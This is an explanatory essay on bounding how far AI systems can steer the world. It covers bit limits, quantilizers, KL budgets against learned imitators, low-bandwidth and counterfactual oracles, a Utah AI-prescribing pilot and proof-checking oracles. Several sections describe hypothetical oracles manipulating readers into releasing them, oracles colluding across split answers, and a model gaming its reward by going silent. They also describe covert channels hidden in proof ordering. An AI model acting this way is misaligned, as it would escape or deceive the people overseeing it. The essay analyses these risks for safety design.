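ΔH is the reduction in entropy from the starting state to the final one. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible without observing the state, and I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state and the action. So each bit the controller observes can remove at most one more bit of uncertainty. The longer paper on the theorem, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH_blind must be the maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one.

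A light switch, for example, is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards, whatever the controller does. If the controller can see the switch, it flips it only when it is on, so the light always ends up off and one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

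Observing 50 bits can add far more than 50 bits of control. Suppose a computer accepts a million-bit message only if it comes with the right 50-bit password, which was chosen at random. A system that doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. Once it has seen the password, it gets all million bits through, which is about a million billion times as much.

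The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which concerns how certain a controller can make the outcome. A system that doesn't know the password can make the outcome almost certain by sending any guess, since the computer will almost surely discard the message. But the system can't choose which message the computer accepts. Steering means choosing among outcomes, so the password example is the better guide to how much observation can add to steering.

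A 2026 extension of the theorem comes closer to measuring steering by replacing entropy with the KL divergence between the outcome and a goal. Suppose someone has to go out suitably dressed for the weather, and it rains on half of all days. They could remove all uncertainty about the outcome without knowing the weather by staying at home every day, which guarantees failure. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality therefore can't show that a successful person needs to know anything. The extension measures outcomes against the goal of success. A person who ignores the weather can succeed at most half the time, so someone who succeeds 99% of the time must have used information about it. The extended inequality includes a correction term, which makes it somewhat looser than the original.

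The k-fold bound holds however much a system observes. Suppose the system outputs only the password, chosen from 2^50 guesses that are equally likely to be right. A random guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^50, and k is 2^50, so the bound is exactly 1. A system that has seen the password is certain to guess it, which reaches the bound but doesn't exceed it.

The maintenance schedules work the same way. Suppose each of the 1,024 schedules has the same one-in-a-billion risk, because each fails in a different rare kind of storm. A system that can't forecast storms can't raise the risk through its choice, even if it has more schedules of the same kind to choose from. With perfect forecasts, it can pick the schedule that will fail in the coming storm, which raises the risk to about one in a million, and each extra bit of output doubles that risk.

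A system with no observations can also reach the bound if one of the schedules it can choose from carries all the risk, since it may happen to prefer that one. A designer therefore can't relax the bound just because a system knows little. Removing the dangerous schedule would be safer, but the designer would need to know which one it is.

### The objection from a few lines of code

The data-processing inequality can seem to prove too much. A few lines of code sent to the right computer might start a program far more capable than the system that wrote them, and that program might change the whole world. It seems odd to call this a small amount of influence.

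Part of the answer is that even a few lines of code can contain many bits. Two hundred characters of basic English text can carry about 1,300 bits, far too many for the k-fold bound to be useful. But the objection also applies without free text. If the powerful program already exists and the system can only choose between "start it" and "leave it off", its one-bit output determines whether the program changes the world.

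By the KL measure, the system has still steered very little. A coin toss would have started the program half the time, so everything the program does was already fairly likely under the baseline, and the system has at most doubled its chance. The system also can't choose what the program will do. Picking which of a million programs to start would take about 20 bits.

This reply is correct about steering, which matters if the worry is that a system will pursue a particular aim of its own. It is much less reassuring if most of the available outcomes are bad, because the system can then cause harm without steering precisely. A vandal with one match can't choose the shape of the fire but can still burn down the building.

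A limit on bits therefore bounds how precisely a system can pick an outcome, but it bounds the size of the effect only if large effects are rare under the baseline. If a random choice from the available options already has a 50% chance of starting something enormous, a limit that lets the system double that chance gives no protection.

The company could estimate a figure such as one in a billion by trying random schedules and counting blackouts. If it tries n schedules and sees no blackouts, it can be 95% confident that the average risk is below about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a blackout, that limit is 0.3%. Doubling it for a menu of two gives 0.6%, which may be good enough for some purposes. For a menu of 1,024, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. To bring the limit for that menu below 1%, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a blackout. To confirm an average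 risk of one in a billion, it would need about three billion.

Trials have a great advantage over calculation because they include causal paths nobody has thought of. But they miss harm that appears only after the trial ends, and their results reflect the power grid as it was during the trial. The company can also calculate the risk from a model of the grid, but that again requires the closed-world assumption. In an open world the k-fold bound still holds, but the designer may not know what number to multiply by k.

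### Quantilizers

Picking at random is a poor baseline for many jobs. Nearly all random strings of text are gibberish, and a robot that moves its motors at random mostly twitches. A system that starts from such a baseline needs many bits to do anything useful. Human behaviour is a better baseline, because people often do the job reasonably well and seldom cause a catastrophe.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a proposal on this idea in a 2016 paper. A *quantilizer* ranks possible actions by expected usefulness, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a stock-trading system whose only instruction is to make money. A system that maximised profit might crash the market. A quantilizer would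 be less likely to do so, because people rarely take actions that would cause a crash.

Write B(a) for the chance of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its chance under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction q of the distribution raises the chance of each remaining action by a factor of at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, as long as no cost is negative. MIRI reports that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

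This is the k-fold bound with 1/q in place of k. The earlier derivation replaced P(a | o) with 1, which is k times the chance of picking a at random. Taylor's argument replaces Q(a) with 1/q times the chance that a human-like pick would be a. A 10% quantilizer has about 3.3 bits of freedom, and a 1% quantilizer has about 6.6. A designer can get a similar guarantee by having a person write four plans and letting the AI choose one. That choice carries two bits, so it can raise the risk of any bad event at most fourfold.

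Quantilizers have the same weakness when used repeatedly. Ten decisions in a row, each drawn from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution. A designer can quantilize the whole sequence at once to keep the factor at ten, but then the system has only 3.3 bits for all ten decisions.

The guarantee also depends on what kinds of harm the base distribution contains. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) separates the stated goal from everything else the designer wants but has left out. If the left-out part can only make things worse, or can improve them only by a limited amount, Taylor's guarantee holds. If it can be hugely good or hugely bad, there is no guarantee. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions have an unseen benefit of $1 million and the other half an unseen cost of $1 million.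 On average the person does no harm. A quantilizer that happened to keep only the harmful half would lose $1 million every time, because the benefits would no longer offset the costs.

In real life, the risk of ordinary behaviour may be neither small nor well known. *When to use quantilization* warns that, for an AI with a very general task, even actions copied from people could have complex effects far into the future. A chance remark, for example, could lead to a marriage or a fatal car crash. People accept this risk because the good and bad surprises roughly balance, but the k-fold bound counts only the bad ones.

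Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated games, giving each system a flawed goal and measuring how well it did at the real one. In one game, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. Systems trained to maximise the flawed goal scored highly on it but badly on the real one, and quantilizers did better than these systems in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer that chose from the top 1% also clearly beat imitating people, but in the other two games imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing. The games were small and the systems only approximated true quantilizers, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work in an open world.

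### Budgets measured against a learned imitator

Language model developers use a softer version of the same idea. They first train a model to predict text that people have written, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the first model, as measured by KL divergence. This keeps the final model close to human-like behaviour without restricting it to a fixed menu of outputs. However, the first model only predicts what people would do, and its predictions can be wrong.

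*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that two small KL divergences don't necessarily add up to another small one. Suppose a trusted person never takes some dangerous action, and a model that imitates the person gives it a chance of one in a thousand. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure of prediction, since the person's behaviour diverges from its predictions by only 0.0014 bits. A new system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would.

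The gap is likely to be largest in new situations, where a careful imitator can't rule out much. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such explanation is the rule "behave normally until some event that has never happened before, then pursue the reward by any means". The rule fits the imitator's data because the event has never happened. If the rule is short, the imitator has to give it some weight, so a system can follow it while keeping the KL divergence small. The size of the divergence depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the event, not on how long the system goes on behaving this way afterwards.

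More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes slightly longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Their experiment shows a mild form of the problem. They trained a system to play a teacher talking with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The base model, Mixtral, also wrote the student's part. For each conversation, they gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits), spread over a transcript of 256 tokens.

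With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used much of that limit early to switch to sending empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Staying silent after that used almost none of the limit, because a model that predicts text assigns a high probability to silence once both sides of a conversation have gone silent. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with less success. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat system's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat system's 85% of the time.

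A system with a limit of 10 nats can make certain something that the base model would do in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the system exceeded its limit as measured against people, even though it stayed within the limit as measured against the model. Because the limit also looked tiny per token, at about a twentieth of a bit, they advise developers to watch the total for the whole conversation.

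A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment confirms only part of the reasoning behind it. The experiment does show that a system can exploit an imitator's uncertainty within a limit of about 29 bits. Twenty-nine bits would also be nearly enough to make one of a billion equally likely options certain, so a limit of that size would not be a strong guarantee even if it were measured against a perfect model of people.

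Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the chance of an action, so a KL budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the person. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder as the probability of stopping to ask a person for help. They cite a proof that such requests become rare over time.

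Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Its guarantee holds only if the true model is among those the imitator considers, and if an action has the same effect whether the imitator or a person takes it.

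## Oracles with short answer lists or no motive to influence readers

A limit on how many bits a system can output applies whatever the system's aims are, so designers have to allow for one that always picks the worst answer. If they could remove the system's reasons for picking harmful answers, they might safely let it say more. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two oracles based partly on this principle and make pessimistic assumptions about both. In their model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible output would eventually lead people to release it from confinement, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximises its reward will therefore choose that output. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't choose it because it isn't on the list of allowed answers. Their counterfactual oracle could still produce it, but gets no reward for any answer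 that people read.

### A vetted menu and a reward that ends with the episode

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list of permitted answers and make sure none of them could lead to the oracle's release. If they want it to give more general answers, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages. This safeguard is weaker because nobody has read all the messages it permits, and the estimate may be wrong.

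Armstrong and O'Rourke check the list of allowed answers for only one kind of harm, the oracle's escape. The "yes" that lost a scholar a grant would pass their test. A designer worried about other effects has to check the answers for those too.

The oracle's reward must also be episodic, meaning that it depends only on what happens before the current episode ends. Otherwise, the oracle might give a series of answers that are safe one at a time but together lead to its release. Suppose the menu L is a list of companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. If r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle names, its reward is

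R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

If the list has three companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for the worst. The episode ends when the oracle receives its reward, so it would get nothing extra for an answer that made investors trust it more next month.

### When naming an answer makes it correct

An episodic reward still gives the oracle an incentive to influence events during the week. People see the oracle's answer, and if they buy the shares it names, the price may rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

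For example, suppose shares in companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle stayed silent. When the oracle names a company, investors' reaction adds a fixed amount to that company's rise.

| Extra rise from being named | Companies that finish first if named |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | A |
| 2 points | A or B |
| 5 points | A, B or C |

Only the first row is top answer preserving. In the last row, every answer earns the full reward, so the reward no longer favours the company that would have done best anyway. An accident of the oracle's training may then decide which company it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst ones to ask, because the oracle's answer determines the outcome more than it describes it.

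The designer can't tell which row applies without knowing how strongly investors will react. Questions avoid this problem if their outcome doesn't depend on how people react to the prediction. For example, an oracle's forecast doesn't change tomorrow's rainfall, though a forecast of rain can still keep people away from the beach.

### Safe answers that form an unsafe pair

A list of answers short enough to vet may be too short to answer the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and therefore needs ten bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle can give only 32 answers, but their combined output could be any of 1,024 messages, which nobody has vetted. If one of those messages would persuade its readers to release the oracles,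 each oracle can supply half of it, and both will get more reward than they would by answering the question.

The remedy is to check the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from what the second one adds. This works only for questions whose parts people can check separately. If the first answer names one of 32 libraries that might own a lost manuscript, a librarian can look through that library's purchase records before anyone asks which of its 32 storerooms to search. But nobody can check the first half of a ten-bit code number without the second half.

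Checking each half removes the oracles' reason to collude, but they can still produce a dangerous message. If one of the 1,024 possible messages is dangerous, colluding oracles will produce it every time. Two oracles that answer at random will produce it about 0.1% of the time, and two accurate oracles will produce it whenever it is the right answer.

Users can also deliberately combine short answers into a long one. spenser n, a contributor to LessWrong, imagines somebody who wants a program for taking over the world and asks a yes/no oracle whether its first bit is 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Spelling out 200 characters of basic English text this way takes about 1,300 questions, which a simple script could ask. spenser n concludes that an oracle's constraints provide no real safety benefit.

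That conclusion is too strong. Designers who followed Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice would refuse a question about the first bit of an unwritten program, because nobody can check the answer. They could also limit the number of answers. Twenty yes/no answers can spell out only three characters, although a user with 100 accounts could get 300 unless the designers counted answers across accounts. An oracle with a short answer list therefore needs rules about who may ask, what they may ask and how often.

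### Prescribing from a short list in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne medicine in Utah, in a state-authorised pilot. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, said that its clinicians handle other kinds of medicine, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

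Patients must be at least 18. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and about 10 to 15 minutes later they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out how doctors' involvement will decrease:

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
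| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no serious adverse events.

Risks are much easier to estimate for this menu than for most plans an AI might invent. The company chose acne because doctors understand its treatment well from decades of clinical evidence. Most of the harm a cream can do happens to the person using it, fairly soon, and Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins and can message a doctor. Suppose the list held eight creams, and each would cause a serious reaction in one in 10,000 of the app's users if every user received it. By the k-fold bound, even an AI that gave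 every patient the worst cream for them could cause such reactions in at most eight in 10,000 users. Nobody could do that calculation for eight new plans to reorganise a country's hospitals, because the plans would have no track record, their effects might take years to appear, and the country could try only one at a time.

The pilot's results will be less precise than the evidence about the creams. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%. The first 100 patients will reveal even less about what the AI would do alone, because two doctors will have stopped any prescription they thought dangerous. Agreement with the doctors is a better test at that stage, but the target still allows them to reject five prescriptions in 100. At that rate, an app writing 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage would write about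 50 that a doctor would reject, and the monthly sample would include about five of them. Many of those disagreements might be over which of two reasonable creams to use. Fadul also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests may reveal common errors but can't show how real patients respond to the AI's decisions.

The list leaves open whether the patient has acne at all. A safe cream can still do harm if it delays treatment for something else. Fadul hopes that AI will leave dermatologists more time for serious conditions such as melanoma, a skin cancer. But a doctor who sees a patient about acne may also notice a suspicious mole, and an app that scans only the face won't find one on the patient's back. The pilot could speed up treatment for some cancers and delay it for others. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, said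 that the company's monthly reports cover matters such as the number of patients and the outcomes it observes. Such reports would probably miss both effects.

Even a familiar medicine can be wrong for a particular patient at a given time. Utah has a separate pilot in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, so a clinician has already judged each medicine suitable for the patient. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that a renewal can still require judging whether the patient's condition has changed, a laboratory test is overdue, or a new medicine interacts with the old one. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board also signed a letter of concern about that pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

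The list may also grow. Nolla is exploring prescriptions for birth control, and Fadul hopes that patients as young as 13 will eventually be able to use the service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal, but the parties can amend that proposal if they all sign. The agreement also forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm caused by the AI's outputs. This gives the company a reason to look for harms to patients that nobody considered when writing the list.

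### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

Many useful questions have no short list of answers that anyone could vet. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, because its safety depends on when it receives a reward.

Suppose people ask it for a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and it gives the answer o. With some small probability, an *erasure* occurs, which means that nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

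R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². Its expected value is

−Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

An unread answer can't change the variance, Var(F), so the oracle does best by making the second term zero. Since only erasures count, its best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by misleading readers, because an answer that is read earns no reward, and a misleading answer would be less accurate if it went unread.

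Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design on 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict each company's profit. When nobody read the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second made 24, and so on down to zero for the last. When people did read it, investors and customers reacted. If x is the profit the company would have made without a published prediction and p is the prediction, its actual profit was

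0.7x + 0.6p

The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. If a company would make a profit of 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the network would predict 6. Once people read that prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low by 1.8. A self-confirming prediction p would satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

| Prediction | Profit after people read it | Error | Change from the unread profit |
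|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | +4.5 |

An oracle that was rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers would learn to predict 10.5. It would look like the better forecaster and would move the company's profit two and a half times as far. Over all 26 companies, a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 when people read its predictions. These errors are a deliberate tradeoff in the design, since the oracle is predicting a world in which it has no influence.

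A counterfactual oracle is more valuable when several different predictions could each come true because they were published. In the earlier example of a bank run, a published forecast of either 5% or 95% would prove correct. The oracle would give the bank's chance of failure without any forecast, which is 5%, and it would have no incentive to cause the panic by forecasting 95%.

But the company that would have made 6 still makes 7.8. The reward gives the oracle no reason to exploit investors' reactions, and the oracle does not try to raise the company's profit. Investors react as they did before, though, so publishing the prediction still raises that profit by 30%.

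The reward also limits what people can ask, because the automatic system must be able to score the answer. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Learning is also slow. If erasures occur 1% of the time, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scored answers. A higher rate would speed up learning, but people would lose more answers.

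### A sealed room and a system without goals

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), apply a similar idea to an agent that converses with a person over many steps. The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Nothing outside the room can affect the agent's rewards during the episode, so it gains nothing by persuading the operator to do something outside. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually has no incentive to seek power in the outside world. It may have such an incentive at first, because it has to learn how its rewards work. The operator also leaves the room when the episode ends, so what the agent has said can still affect the outside world.

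In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals and would be designed to understand the world rather than change it. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to reflect its uncertainty. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea. If the design works, the AI's answers won't serve any hidden aim, but they may still affect the world, for example if a government closes a border because the AI rates an event 90% likely.

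### Effects that don't need a motive

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives an example of a huge accidental effect. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. The AI had no goals involving the election and couldn't have predicted how the apricots would affect it.

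Their own proposal is to make an AI maximise

U = u − μR

where u measures success at its task, R measures how different the world is from one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ sets how much that difference counts. They argue that R should not count the breakfast as a high impact, because any number of small things could have swung such a close election. That is reasonable for a measure meant to detect an AI taking control, since nobody steered the result. It is no help to a designer who has promised that the AI's effects will be small, because the country still has a different leader. An oracle with no motive to influence its readers can have effects of this kind with every answer it gives.

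Readers also have their own motives. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can use. In one example, a treasure is in one of two places, and each player chooses one place to search. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1, and if both find it they get 1/2 each. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, her average rises to 3/4. If both learn it, they always split the treasure and she is back to 1/2. The attacker can use the answer even though it is a single bit and the AI aims to help the defender.

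They also prove, more generally, that in a large class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets the attacker work out his. The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can solve problems about as hard as systems of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues show that in some other games the AI can help the defender and not the attacker by revealing only part of its information. A well-chosen menu of answers could therefore reduce misuse, but its designer would have to tailor it to a particular conflict.

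### Several oracles at once

The counterfactual design works less well when people consult more than one oracle. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own answer stayed hidden, but in that scenario people can still read the other oracle's answer.

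Suppose that investors react to the average of the predictions they see. Under the 26-company experiment's formula, for the company with an unread profit of 6, if the second oracle predicts 6, the first one's best answer is 7.8. The second one's best answer then becomes 8.88. Repeating these steps leads both oracles towards 10.5, the only value at which each is correct given the other's answer. This is the self-confirming prediction that the design would have avoided with one oracle.

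A single organisation can cause the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would hold back, since people who wanted an answer would probably rephrase the question and ask again. They suggest making the oracle predict a world where nobody can build oracles at all. But nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this, and that world might be too different from ours for the predictions to be useful.

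### Training may produce a different motive

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes an oracle that maximises exactly the reward they specified. But developers can't choose a model's motive directly. They adjust the model until its answers score well, and several motives can lead to the same answers.

Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records, none of which includes a case where the oracle's own prediction changed the outcome. In training, a model that ignores its influence therefore makes the same predictions as one that would exploit it, but the two could behave very differently once people act on their answers. Training only on erasures, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, gives better evidence because the questions then come from a world where people normally read the answers.

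Even so, a model could have learned to reduce its total error over all future questions. It could then lower that total by giving an answer that led people to ask fewer or easier questions. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce oracles that consider each prediction separately, but say current methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it.

A menu enforced by ordinary software limits an oracle's answers whatever motive training produces, but a counterfactual oracle with the wrong motive is an unrestricted oracle. Its long answers may be part of a plan its designers thought they had ruled out. Designers could combine the two approaches by rewarding an oracle only for unread answers and also giving it a short menu, but the result would have the drawbacks of both.

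### Whether such oracles would be useful enough

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask these oracles. He acknowledged that making the oracles safe also makes them less useful, because users can't ask whatever they like or discuss an unclear answer at length, and a counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world they don't live in.

In his main example, a million AI safety projects need funding. A counterfactual oracle could name the team most likely to outperform others. If an erasure occurred, people would fund two random teams and compare them after a year. But a random pair would include any particular team only twice in a million erasures, so an oracle rewarded only for the team it named would almost never get feedback. A low-bandwidth oracle avoids this problem because people read its answer and fund the team it names, though the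 money itself could make that team succeed.

One entrant suggested a more ambitious use, which was to have a counterfactual oracle predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum so that researchers could read their own work early. Another worried in reply that a different AI might have written some of those posts to manipulate people. The oracle would then reproduce the manipulation accurately, even though it had no motive to manipulate anyone.

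A broader objection is that people will prefer AI agents, which can act without waiting for somebody to read an answer. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, attributes this argument to a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern. On this view, companies would have an economic incentive to build agents even if somebody built a safe oracle, and getting everyone to refrain would be very hard.

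Byrnes replies that every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe competitor, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles are a good place to stop. He thinks an oracle could already provide much of what people want from advanced AI, including advice on building better oracles or a safe agent. A rogue employee would probably find it harder to turn an oracle into an agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. Outside auditors might also be able to enforce a simple rule that AGIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen".

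Byrnes assumes that researchers will succeed in building superintelligent oracles that always answer honestly and without manipulation, a problem that remains unsolved. He offered the argument with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The argument is still a fair reply to people who say that safe oracles would be pointless even if somebody could build them.

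The pixel rule would help auditors more than it would limit the AI's effects. As one reader replied to Byrnes, the pixels also change what happens in the brain of the person reading them. Another pointed out that keeping a human technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that some users gain an advantage by leaving people out, as in high-speed work like high-frequency trading. Utah's pilot also stops requiring two doctors to approve each prescription once the first 100 patients have been treated and the AI has met its targets, because much of the reason for using the AI is to spare patients the wait for a doctor.

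## What checking an output can and cannot establish

Software can be very reliable, and software that checked prescriptions in a second would spare Utah's acne patients the wait for a doctor. How much protection such a *checker* gives depends on whether it certifies a property of the output itself, the output's effect in a model, or its effect in the actual world.

### From the output to the world

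Suppose an AI system writes a two-day release schedule for a dam above a town. The schedule gives the amount of water to release each day, in millions of cubic metres. The reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres and now holds 80 million. A few lines of code can verify that the schedule consists of two numbers between 0 and 25. To rely on this result, people only have to trust the code and the definition of a valid schedule.

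A more ambitious checker could certify that the reservoir won't overflow in a stated model. If V is the volume at the start of a day, I the inflow and R the release, the model is

V_next = V + I − R

with any inflow from 0 to 30 allowed each day. If the schedule releases 20 on both days, the reservoir holds at most 90 after one day and 100 after two, so the checker accepts it. Releasing 15 a day could leave 110, so the checker rejects that.

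Checking the output against the equation can't tell the town whether anyone will get hurt. A storm could bring 40 million cubic metres of water in a day, or a gate could jam. Even if the model describes the reservoir perfectly, releasing 20 million cubic metres could sweep away a campsite downstream, and the equation doesn't account for the people there.

| What the checker certifies | Example | What people have to assume |
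|---|---|---|
| A property of the output | Both releases are between 0 and 25 | The code is correct and tests the property people meant |
| An effect in a stated model | The modelled reservoir doesn't overflow | All of the above, and the model and the definition of overflow say what their authors meant |
| An effect in the actual world | Nobody near the river gets hurt | All of the above, and the model allows for everything that matters |

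Testing the schedule more carefully can't establish the last assumption, because that assumption is about the river. People can collect evidence for it by measuring flows and walking the bank, but they can't prove it the way they can prove the arithmetic.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Checking works best in mathematics. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a simple program can check every step without knowing how anyone found the proof.

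Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an oracle based on this fact. The page is a dialogue between Alice, who wants a safe AI that answers questions, and Bob, who finds fault with each version. Alice suggests sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and later limiting its answers to a few bits. She would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could use any answer to steer the future towards those goals.

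In Alice's final version, people choose a theorem in advance. The AI submits a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of their subject. A trusted program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the program. Bob agrees that this might work.

The design improves on an ordinary yes/no oracle because the AI can't fake a 1. If the checker works, a 1 shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the AI's goals are. A 0 could mean that the theorem has no proof, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it.

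For a theorem with no proof, the AI has no choice and its output carries zero bits. For a theorem it can prove, it can submit the proof or withhold it, so it controls one bit. If people ask about 20 theorems and the AI can prove 12 of them, it controls at most 12 bits, enough for 4,096 patterns of results. For this limit to hold, people also have to release each result at a time they fixed in advance. If the AI could choose among 1,000 different seconds, the timing would carry almost ten bits even if every result were the same.

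Bob's remaining objection is that the oracle is useless. Alice's example is to ask it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says the oracle might put some parts of mathematics decades ahead, but it would put his own field, the mathematics of safe AI, ahead by only a week or a month, because the work there is mostly thinking up theorems. Alice then proposes that the AI suggest theorems too, and Bob answers that this would give it a rich output channel again.

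### What else a valid proof can carry

Mathematicians also want the proof, because they learn methods from it, but reading it gives the AI back much of the freedom that Alice took away. Let N be the number of valid proofs short enough to submit. The AI can show people any one of them or none, so the channel carries up to

log2(N + 1) bits

A proof with 30 steps that can come in any order has 30! valid arrangements, so the choice of order can encode about 108 bits. The choice of variable names can encode more.

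Designers could reduce N to 1 by accepting only the shortest proof, breaking ties alphabetically. But the checker would then have to establish that no shorter proof exists, which can take far longer than checking the proof it was given.

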